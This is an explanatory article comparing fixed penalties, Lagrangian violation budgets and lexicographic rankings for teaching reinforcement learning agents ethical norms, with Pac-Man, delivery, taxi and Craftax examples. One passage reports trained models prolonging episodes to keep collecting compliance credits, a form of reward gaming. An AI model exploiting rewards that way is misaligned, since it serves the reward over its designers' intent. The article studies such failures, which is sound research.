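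Exact embedding guarantees that every optimal policy is ethical-optimal when the weight is above the threshold. The 2024 version aims only for an environment with at least one approximately ethical near-equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its own policy. Even this is unproven, because measuring ε requires knowing each agent's best response. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) state in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* that the computed weight is an approximation and that the environment carries no theoretical guarantee of ethical behaviour. The binary search version also assumes, without proof, that a large enough weight exists. The case for these weights is therefore that agents trained with them behaved well in the researchers' games.

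### Searching for penalties in Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues treat penalties as settings to tune, like a learning rate. In each trial, software picks a penalty between 50 and 5,000 for each norm. Five agents train with those penalties and play 1,000 games each, and the software uses their average results to choose the next penalties to try. They ran 100 trials for each set of norms. The method doesn't require a model of the maze, but it requires training 500 agents per set. For the sets that take 20 million training steps, each agent takes about five hours on one processor core, so all 500 take about 2,500 hours.

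The search also needs a way to rank the results. Neufeld and colleagues use

(average game score ÷ highest possible score) + Σ b^rank × (share of possible violations avoided)

The sum is over the norms, and more important norms have higher ranks. Neufeld and colleagues set the base b to 10, well below the value required for a strict ranking.

This formula also fixes how many game points a violation is worth. Suppose the only norm forbids eating ghosts. The highest possible game score is 1,795 and Pac-Man can eat at most four ghosts, so sparing one more ghost adds 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 to the result, as much as an extra 4,488 game points would. The designer still has to decide how much a violation matters, but can do so separately from choosing a penalty that gets the agent to learn the desired behaviour. The formula also uses averages, which can hide bad games. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical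 Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, methods with similar average results differed by a factor of two in their worst tenth of episodes.

For the ban on eating ghosts, the search selected a penalty of 1,637, although eating a ghost earns only 200 points. The best of 100 noisy trials usually scores well partly by luck, so Neufeld and colleagues then trained 20 new agents with each of two algorithms, a deep Q-network (DQN) and PPO, and had each agent play 10,000 games.

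| Algorithm | Penalty | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | None | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| DQN | 1,637 | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| PPO | None | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| PPO | 1,637 | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |

The DQN agent ate 3.70 fewer ghosts, which would have been worth about 740 points, but its score fell by only 621. It played the rest of the game better than before and won more often, so the lower score is not a sign that the penalty damaged learning.

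The penalty of 1,637 is about eight times the value of a ghost, but the threshold may be lower. Beyond a certain size, larger penalties changed little, so many values would have worked almost equally well, and the search was not designed to find the smallest. Neufeld and colleagues saw the same thing when they ran the search on the merchant's map. It found different penalties from the minimal ones calculated in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, but the merchant learned the same policy. In Pac-Man, a larger penalty may also help prevent accidents. The ghosts wander at random and Pac-Man can eat one unintentionally, so a higher penalty gives it more reason to keep its distance.

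A penalty can also discourage behaviour that the norms allow. In another set, Pac-Man was permitted to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. The DQN agent ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game, slightly more than without norms, but the PPO agent ate only 0.73, down from 1.82. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart, in which case its agent was avoiding ghosts in general. It scored about 250 fewer points per game than the DQN agent.

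The choice of b matters more when there are several norms. Neufeld and colleagues tested it with two. The higher norm obliges Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, and the lower one forbids eating the orange ghost. The higher norm can be violated at most once per game and the lower one twice, so at b = 10, avoiding one violation of the higher norm makes up for as many as 20 violations of the lower, and at b = 61, for as many as 122.

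Recalculating the results of all the trials for any b required no further training. The best penalties changed at values of b near 6.9, 11.5 and 61. As noted earlier, a larger base mostly increased violations of the lower norm, and here the extra orange ghosts also raised the game score. A designer who had picked 12 instead of 10 would have ended up with different penalties, because the change near 11.5 lies between them.

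The search can also miss better penalties. For the same two norms, DQN agents trained with the selected penalties broke the higher norm in 17 per cent of games and ate 0.21 orange ghosts per game. With an alternative set of penalties, the figures were 8 per cent and 0.05. The alternative is clearly better by the search's formula, although its agents scored about 40 fewer game points.

### How a large penalty can harm learning

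A large penalty can prevent the delivery agent from discovering its best policy. Suppose that early in training, an agent that leaves the depot reaches the door by road one time in ten, for a discounted reward of 5 points, and strays into the school yard one time in fifty. Leaving the depot is then worth 0.5 points minus a fiftieth of the penalty. With a penalty of 12, that is 0.26 points, which is better than the 0 points for staying. With a penalty of 1,000, it is −19.5, so the agent soon learns to stay at the depot. It then gets no more experience of the road and never finds out that it could drive to the door safely.

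If the reward penalizes violations but includes nothing for finishing the task, doing nothing can be the best policy. In the *RLVP* experiment (July 2026) without an outcome reward, a language model was learning to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. The model lost reward for each step that Lean rejected and earned nothing for a finished proof, so it did best by attempting nothing, and training ended in zero success. When it also earned credit for progress, it still collapsed in two of three training runs but reached perfect success in the other. Three conditions without penalties avoided collapse in every run.

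Adding a reward for success helps only if the agent sometimes succeeds. The training method in *RLVP* has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all earn the same reward for the outcome, and only the penalties make their scores differ. The attempt that did the least may then score highest. This could also explain why many of the penalised agents in NormGym learned to stand still.

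Poor exploration can make the right behaviour impossible to learn, whatever the size of the reward or penalty. In another *RLVP* experiment, a model had to read an access file and request permission before it could write to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The model never read the access file, even when its instructions contained the rule, so a reward for reading the file had no effect. A single demonstration was enough for it to reach a 100% success rate. A heavy penalty can cause the same problem for the delivery agent if the agent learns to stay in the depot before it has ever completed the road.

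Agents also struggle to learn from a penalty that arrives long after the decision that caused it. When Pac-Man breaks the obligation to eat a ghost, it is penalized only once it reaches 100 points, by which time it may have passed up several chances. If another norm forbids eating ghosts, the penalty for eating one is immediate. Neufeld and colleagues could not train good agents for this conflict from images of the screen, and they blame the delay. A larger penalty can make up for discounting, but it doesn't help a learning agent work out which of its earlier moves to change.

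Large penalties can also make neural network training unstable. After an unexpected reward, the algorithm adjusts the network by an amount that depends on the error in its estimate. In a game where a pellet is worth 10 points, a penalty of 5,000 can produce an error hundreds of times larger than usual. Because one network estimates the values of all states, the correction can spoil its estimates for states unrelated to the violation. Mayoral Macau and colleagues give this kind of instability as one reason to look for the smallest penalty weight that works.

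### Rules for a workable penalty

*RLVP* offers four rules for avoiding these problems:

1. Penalise specific actions that software can check, such as deleting a database. Do not penalise a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking none.
2. Keep a reward for completing the task, and never train on the penalty alone.
3. Pair the penalty with a credit for the corresponding compliant action.
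4. Make sure the agent tries the compliant action early in training, if necessary by showing it a few demonstrations, and check compliance with a fixed rule instead of a learned judge that the agent could fool.

The best evidence that penalties can work without causing inaction comes from a test in which a small language model issued real commands to a computer. When trained only on outcomes, the model took 3.71 harmful actions per episode. Adding a penalty for these actions reduced that to 0.66, while productive actions rose from about 4 to 13. Task success was about the same, at 12 and 10 per cent. Because both rates are so low, the test provides little evidence about whether a penalty would hold back a more capable model.

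The third rule still carries some of the risk described earlier, that an agent may prolong its run to collect rewards for compliance. *RLVP* reduces this risk by giving credit for meeting a specific obligation, such as making a required check, and not for every step without a violation. But in one experiment, models that kept receiving these credits after they had learned the task drifted into needlessly long episodes.

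*RLVP* remedies this by phasing out both the credits and the penalties once the agent complies reliably. That is reasonable for rules that the agent gains nothing by breaking. In the school yard example, it would be a mistake if the agent kept learning, because the shortcut earns more than the road without the penalty. The rules also don't specify how large a penalty should be, so a designer still has to calculate it or search for it.

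### Telling a bad penalty from bad learning

A trained agent may misbehave because misbehaviour earns the most reward under the chosen penalties, or because the algorithm failed to find a policy that earns more. Changing the penalty directly addresses only the first problem. The second may require longer training, demonstrations or a different algorithm.

The earlier Pac-Man conflict, between an obligation to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points and a ban on eating ghosts, shows how hard it can be to tell. DQN agents given penalties that Neufeld and colleagues had chosen using PPO won only 18 per cent of games and averaged 44 points, compared with 909 for PPO. They broke the higher-ranked obligation in 41 per cent of games and ate a ghost in only about 9 per cent. In roughly half of their games, they avoided both penalties because they neither ate a ghost nor reached the 100 points at which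 the obligation fell due.

This looks like a failure to learn, but it could be a sensible response to the reward. If the penalty for eating a ghost is larger than everything Pac-Man could earn afterwards, stalling is the better choice. To find out, a designer can score both learned policies with the same combined reward. Let p be the penalty for eating a ghost and h the penalty for failing to eat one in time. The PPO agents scored 865 more game points, broke the obligation 0.37 times less per game and ate 0.94 more ghosts. Ignoring discounting, their policy is better if

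865 + 0.37h > 0.94p

or, equivalently, if p is less than about 921 + 0.39h. Below that limit, the DQN agents missed a policy that would have earned them more. Above it, stalling earned more than what PPO had learned, and the penalties themselves were at fault.

DQN can at least handle a version of this conflict. Neufeld and colleagues added a norm that Pac-Man must stop for a turn after eating a ghost, then searched for penalties again. The DQN agents won 77 per cent of games and broke the main obligation in 12 per cent.

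A designer who has trained only one agent can compare it with a simple handwritten policy, such as always taking the road. If the handwritten policy earns more under the combined reward, the agent has not learned the optimal policy. If it earns less, the agent's policy may still not be optimal, because an untried policy could earn more.

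## Limits and rankings in place of a fixed penalty

A designer tuning a penalty usually has a level of compliance in mind and adjusts the penalty until the trained agents reach it. The designer can specify that level more directly by setting a violation budget and letting training find the penalty that keeps the agent within it, or by ranking the norm above the task so that the agent never weighs one against the other.

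### Training with a violation budget

With a budget, the agent's problem becomes

maximise the task return, subject to N ≤ d

where N is the average number of violations per episode and d is the budget. The usual way to solve this still subtracts a penalty for each violation, but the penalty, λ, changes during training. It is the Lagrange multiplier of the problem. After each round of training, the algorithm sets

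λ ← max(0, λ + η(N − d))

The step size, η, controls how fast the penalty changes. The penalty rises while violations exceed the budget and falls while they are under it, but never below zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier a "learned price of constraint violation".

Suppose the delivery agent may drive through the school yard on one trip in ten, so d is 0.1. Let λ start at 0 and η be 5, and assume that the agent finds its best route in every round:

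| Round | Penalty λ | Best route | Violations per trip | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yard | 1 | +4.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | Yard | 1 | +4.5 |
| 3 | 9.0 | Yard | 1 | +4.5 |
| 4 | 13.5 | Road | 0 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 13.0 | Road | 0 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 12.5 | Road | 0 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 12.0 | Road | 0 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 11.5 | Yard | 1 | +4.5 |
| 9 | 16.0 | Road | 0 | −0.5 |

The penalty rises past the threshold of 11.72, though no one has calculated that threshold, and then gradually falls until the yard again yields more reward than the road. From round 8 the pattern repeats every ten rounds, with one round in the yard and nine on the road, so the average exactly matches the budget.

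With a budget of zero, the penalty can rise but never fall. It goes from 0 to 5, 10 and then 15, where it stays because the agent switches to the road. But an agent that explores at random will still enter the yard occasionally, so the penalty will keep rising as long as the exploration lasts.

The swings in the table also occur in real training. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trained simulated robots to reach goals or press buttons while limiting their contact with hazards. In most of the environments, the standard update made violations oscillate or overshoot the limit. A larger step size reduced the oscillations, but a very large one made the penalty fluctuate wildly and lowered the task return. The standard update reacts only to the accumulated excess over the limit, so they used a method from machine control,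 adding terms for the current excess and for how fast violations are rising. These terms damped the oscillations and prevented much of the overshoot.

A designer who uses a budget still has numbers to tune, including the multiplier's starting value. *CSPO* reports that a large initial multiplier often made a standard algorithm too cautious, while a small one could lead to prolonged violations.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that these numbers are easier to tune than a penalty. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. None of 20 fixed penalty coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, brought the average to within a percentage point of the target. Fifteen of the same 20 values did when used as step sizes. At the target, the classifier was 84 per cent accurate, compared with 74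 per cent for the fixed coefficient that came closest. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked, but each attempt requires a full training run.

That experiment had to reach an exact level at which the classifier lost no more accuracy than necessary. A norm that allows no avoidable violations is easier to meet, because any penalty above the threshold is enough. The case for adjusting the penalty is therefore stronger when the budget is above zero.

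### Reward scale, and what happens when training stops

Suppose deliveries double in value while the delivery agent is training and λ is 12. The threshold rises to 23.4, so the agent returns to the yard. Three rounds of violations raise the penalty to 16.5, 21 and then 25.5, and the agent goes back to the road. The designer doesn't have to change anything, because the budget is a count of violations and doesn't depend on the value of a delivery.

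The speed of the correction does depend on the reward scale. If the company counts its earnings in cents, the threshold is 1,172, and a penalty that starts at zero and gains 4.5 per round takes 261 rounds to pass it. Stooke and colleagues point out that the step sizes therefore have to grow in proportion to the rewards. They tested rewards at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their original size. With the same settings, training differed greatly between scales, and at the largest scale the penalty had not reached its full value by the end. When they rescaled the penalty term to match the size of the task's influence on the policy, training was almost identical at all three scales.

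Normalising at the wrong step can interfere with the penalty multipliers. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adapts a training method that compares several attempts at the same task. If the algorithm adds the task reward and the penalties and then divides by the spread of the totals, changing one multiplier also changes how much every other term counts. Standardising each term before weighting it avoids this and made the multipliers more stable.

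Once training stops, the multiplier no longer affects anything. The agent keeps its last policy, and if the designer saves the final λ to train another agent on different rewards, it is a fixed penalty again. (Ramirez and colleagues describe a fixed penalty as the special case in which the step size is zero.)

The last policy may not even meet the original budget. The agent may drive through the yard on every trip if training stops after round 8 in the table, but it never does if training stops in one of the next nine rounds. The rate of one trip in ten is an average over the whole sequence of policies, and no single policy has that rate.

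*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this problem goes beyond one badly timed stop. In its example, an agent patrols two regions with a base between them. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base, which it must pass through to change regions. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem exactly, but no fixed set of weights reliably produces this behaviour. If one region is worth more than the other, the agent never visits the less valuable one. If both are worth as much as the base, every policy earns the same reward, including one that stays in one region forever.

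In the solution proposed by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the agent learns a policy for every value of the multiplier, and the system keeps counting violations and updating the multiplier after training. They prove that the agent's behaviour then meets the requirements in the long run and comes close to the best achievable task return. The proof assumes that some policy does strictly better than the requirement, so it does not cover a budget of zero violations, which no policy can beat. The system must also detect violations after deployment. If ice made violations more frequent, the multiplier would rise and move the agent to a more cautious policy, but all of its policies were trained on the old rewards.

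### Ranking the norm above the task

An agent that ranks its objectives keeps two Q-functions, one for the norm and one for the task. In each state, it

1. keeps only the actions with the highest norm value,
2. chooses the one with the highest task value among them.

Alcaraz gives the example of an autonomous taxi in a city where the speed limit is 50 km/h. A customer is waiting at the roadside, but the taxi may not stop on the road because there is a car park nearby:

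| Action | Task value | Norm value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The first step eliminates stopping and speeding, so the taxi drives to the car park at 50 km/h. It would do the same if picking up the customer on the road were worth a million points, because it never compares points with violations. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how many points a violation is worth, or revise that number when the rewards change, and even unbounded task rewards can't outweigh a violation.

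The weakness of this method is that the first step treats any difference in norm value as decisive, even one caused by an error. Suppose that after training, the delivery agent's norm value is −0.001 for staying at the depot and −0.002 for taking the road, when both should be 0. The agent rules out the road and gives up a delivery worth 6.28 points because of a difference of 0.001 violations. The same error would shift the comparison by only 0.012 points for an agent that maximises a weighted sum with a weight of 12, which would not change its choice.

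A tolerance reduces this problem. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two kinds. An absolute threshold keeps every action whose norm value is above a fixed number, and a slack keeps every action whose norm value is within a fixed distance of the best one. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a ranked version of Q-learning converges to the right policy if its tolerance is smaller than the smallest nonzero gap between actions' true values. The designer seldom knows that gap, and it can be tiny when actions differ only in a small risk.

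A larger tolerance allows real violations as well as errors. In another of Alcaraz's examples, three actions have norm values of 0, −0.2 and −1 and task values of 10, 15 and 20. Under a strict ranking, the agent picks the first. With a slack of 0.3, the second is also allowed, and the agent picks it for the extra 5 points. It would do the same for an extra 0.01 points, because the slack limits how much compliance the agent may give up but doesn't set a minimum gain in return. If the agent uses some slack at each of many decisions, the violations can also add up to more than the slack allows at any one decision.

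### Pac-Man, taxis and driving

In the small Pac-Man game, the weighted and ranked agents that Neufeld trained learned the same policy. The maze measures five squares by three and has 11 food pellets and one ghost that moves at random. Pac-Man earns 500 points for winning and loses 500 for being eaten. After 9,000 training games, each agent played 1,000 test games. Neufeld also tested the agents with a supervisor, a program that blocks any move the norms forbid. The weighted and ranked agents had identical results there too:

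| Agent | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms in training | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Weighted or ranked | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| No norms in training | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0.000 |
| Weighted or ranked | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The two methods agree, as the existence theorem predicts for a small environment and a sufficient weight. But neither agent had learned to comply as fully as the game allows. With the supervisor in place, the same agents ate almost no ghosts and won slightly more often, so nearly all of the 0.142 violations per game were avoidable. The agent that had the supervisor but no training on the norm won fewer than half its games, so the supervisor alone was a poor substitute for that training.

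The methods produced different behaviour in a larger maze with two ghosts, where Neufeld estimated the values from a few features of the game instead of storing them in a table. The weighted agent won 91.9 per cent of its games and ate about 0.03 ghosts per game. Two ghosts can trap Pac-Man and force it to eat one, so any movement carries some risk of breaking the norm. The ranked agent therefore stayed at its starting position, where it had no chance of breaking it.

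Alcaraz's ranked taxi did better in a grid world whose three norms forbade driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. It learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of the 79 points available to a compliant taxi. It missed the other 2 because it tracked time too coarsely to know exactly when a norm would change. In a version where an operator sometimes cancelled an exemption from the speed limit, the taxi learned to obey the limit whenever that happened. In another, a taxi allowed one violation cut across a strip of pavement and earned more than the strict one, as intended. These results show that ranking works in this grid world, but Alcaraz did not train a taxi with a penalty for comparison, so they don't show whether ranking works better.

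Rankings also suit agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. *LexiSafe* (2026) trains such agents in phases. In a driving task, it first reduced crashes, then speeding, and finally raised the task reward while keeping both under control. To put speeding ahead of crashes, the researchers only had to swap the first two phases, whereas with penalties they might have had to change both weights.

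### Averages and single episodes

A budget on average violations permits very uneven behaviour. If a van may enter the yard once a day on average, it can enter ten times on Monday and stay out for the next nine days. This may be acceptable for a limit on fuel, where using less on one day makes up for using more on another. It is harder to defend for a norm that protects people, because nine days without entries do not undo the harm done on Monday. A per-episode budget, with each day as an episode, would allow at most one entry on any day.

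No weighted sum of the task return and the number of violations can express that limit. Suppose a van makes five deliveries a day and gains 11.72 points each time it enters the yard. With a penalty of 11, it enters five times a day, and with a penalty of 12, it never enters. No penalty makes it enter once and then stop, because the second entry brings the same gain and the same penalty as the first. At 11.72, every number of entries gives the same total. A Lagrange multiplier has the same limitation, since at any given moment it is a penalty of some size.

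The designer could penalise only entries after the first each day, at 12 points each, as long as the agent's state records whether it has already been in the yard that day. This amounts to penalising a different norm, "do not enter the yard twice in one day". The total penalty can then express the budget because it is no longer a fixed multiple of the number of entries.

If the budget is zero, none of this matters. An episode cannot have a negative number of violations, so an average of zero means practically every episode has none.

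### The Craftax comparison

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley compared these approaches in August 2026 in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights. They set three norms and trained separate agents for each one: do not kill harmless animals, do not harvest more than eight units of wood per episode, and do not kill hostile creatures from more than five squares away. Each violation carried a basic penalty of 10 points. They trained agents in four ways:

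- A fixed penalty of 10 points per violation. In some versions the episode also ended after the first violation or the fourth.
- A weighted sum, with weights between 0.1 and 10 on the basic penalty.
- A Lagrange multiplier, with average budgets between 0.5 and 4 violations per episode.
- A score for the whole episode that counts the task return only if the agent stays within its budget.

For a budget of one violation, the last method multiplies the task return by a number that is close to 1 for up to one violation and close to 0 for two or more, then subtracts a point per violation. An episode with a task return of 35 scores about 34 with one violation and −2 with two. The reward for each step is the change in this score, and the agent can see its totals so far. (Alcaraz warns that multiplying a reward by zero after a violation benefits an agent whose reward is negative, but returns in this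 experiment were around 30 to 37.)

All the agents used the same network and learning algorithm, with three training runs for each setting. Singh and colleagues then tested every agent in a version of the game that counted violations, without penalties or early endings.

The methods were indistinguishable by their averages. An agent without norms had a mean return of 37.1 and killed a harmless animal in 95 per cent of episodes. Every method could reduce the killing to near zero, which lowered the return to about 31 to 32, and the settings in between lay along the same frontier of mean return against mean violations. Singh and colleagues expected this because both averages add up what happens at each step, so some weighted sum can match any point on the frontier. If a method appeared to beat the weighted sums, they had probably been badly trained.

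The methods differed in their worst episodes. Singh and colleagues picked three agents with similar returns and averaged the violations in the worst tenth of each agent's episodes:

| Method | Mean return | Episodes with more than one violation | Violations in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
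| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The figure of 2.20 should be interpreted with care. A weight of 0.1 makes the penalty 1 point per kill, and Singh and colleagues estimate that a kill was worth about 2.5 points of return, so the agent still gained by killing. The agent also broke the norm almost twice as often per step as the other two agents, which would lengthen its worst episodes under any method. Singh and colleagues consider the comparison generous to the weighted sum because its return was higher, but along the frontier a higher return goes with more violations.

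The comparison with the Lagrangian is easier to interpret because the two agents had almost the same return and rate of violations. The per-episode budget had a small advantage there. Its advantage was much larger for the limit on wood, where the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations with the per-episode budget and 3.73 with the Lagrangian, at similar returns. To check whether the difference came from letting the agent see its running totals, Singh and colleagues gave the same information to agents trained on a weighted sum. These agents' worst episodes were about as bad as those of ordinary weighted-sum agents with similar returns, so the benefit came from how the method scores an episode.

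The fixed penalty of 10 points, four times the estimated gain from a kill, also did well when the aim was no killing. In the version that let episodes continue, agents trained with it had a return of 31.8, compared with 30.9 for the per-episode method with a budget of zero, and they committed almost no violations.

All of this evidence comes from one game. In the experiment on wood, one of the three training runs collapsed, and the agents with a per-episode budget had little incentive to use it. The norm about hostile creatures was not a useful test, because even agents without norms hardly ever broke it. Discounting also distorted the per-episode score by up to 3 or 4 points of return. Chance events can still push an agent over its budget in any single episode.

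### What the designer has to specify

The designer must specify a penalty in units of task reward and a budget in number of violations, while a ranking needs only an order (plus a tolerance, in practice). *Position* argues that a stated limit makes a designer more accountable. Anyone can check whether an agent commits fewer than one violation in a hundred trips, and raising that limit is a visible decision. By contrast, lowering a penalty weight can relax the norm just as much but look like routine tuning. In a language-model experiment in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), loosening such a limit made the model's answers more helpful but also more harmful.

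*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* gives another reason to avoid exchange rates, which is that moral objectives usually have no common scale. But it also criticizes fixed rules as brittle when a situation is ambiguous or changing.

The methods differ most when some risk is unavoidable, as on the icy road, where the delivery agent slides into the yard on one trip in ten.

| Method | What the designer sets | If task rewards double before retraining | On the icy road |
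|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Points per violation | The penalty may be too small | Takes the road if the penalty is between 13.0 and 62.8, and stays at the depot above that |
| Average budget | Violations allowed on average | Training finds a new penalty | Takes the road on every trip if the budget is 0.1 |
| Strict ranking | Order of objectives | Nothing to adjust | Stays at the depot |
| Ranking with slack | Order and tolerance | Nothing to adjust | Takes the road if the slack is above 0.1 |
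| Per-episode budget | Violations allowed in each episode | The limit stays valid, but any charge within it may need adjusting | Depends on what counts as an episode |

With an average budget of 0.1, the penalty rises to 13.5 and stops there, because the road now uses exactly the budget. If the designer sets the budget at 0.2 to be safe, the agent uses the surplus to drive through the yard on about one trip in nine. With a budget of 0.05, the agent can stay within the limit only by staying at the depot half the time. If it couldn't stay at the depot, no policy could meet that budget and the penalty would rise without end. Ramirez and colleagues regard such endless growth as a useful sign that a limit is impossible to meet.

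A slack of 0.15 allows the icy road and still rules out the yard. But in dry weather it also allows the lane beside the school fence. The agent takes that lane because it is faster, and one trip in ten crosses into the yard.

A per-episode budget of one violation is useless if each trip is an episode, because the agent can enter the yard on every trip. If an episode is a day with ten trips, the budget rules out most deliberate entries, but a van that always takes the icy road will still slide into the yard more than once on about 26 per cent of days.

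### When a fixed penalty is the better choice

A fixed penalty produces an ordinary reward function, which any standard algorithm can maximise and which stays the same during training. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue for constraints, acknowledge that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that preventing this can require additional settings. The extra computing time is small, about 5 per cent in one of their tests and under 2 per cent in another, so the main drawback is the work needed to make training stable. They also acknowledge that an agent that meets a limit in training may exceed it in new situations, although this is equally true of penalties.

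The objection that a penalty coefficient takes many training runs to find is weaker when the designer can calculate it. In a small environment, ethical embedding gives the threshold before training starts, and a coarse bound may be enough if a large penalty doesn't disrupt learning. A penalty set this way also applies from the first step of training, whereas with a multiplier that starts at zero, the agent can still gain reward from violations until the multiplier is large enough. This matters for a robot that learns in the real world, where violations harm real people while the algorithm is still adjusting the penalty.

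Fixed penalties also suit norms that should give way to a strong enough reason. Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend penalties for soft preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. In the earlier speeding example, a penalty equal to the harm deterred speeding on an errand but not in an emergency. A strict ranking would forbid speeding in both cases unless the norm had an exception. A budget of one speeding trip a month would allow speeding in the first emergency but not in the second, however urgent.
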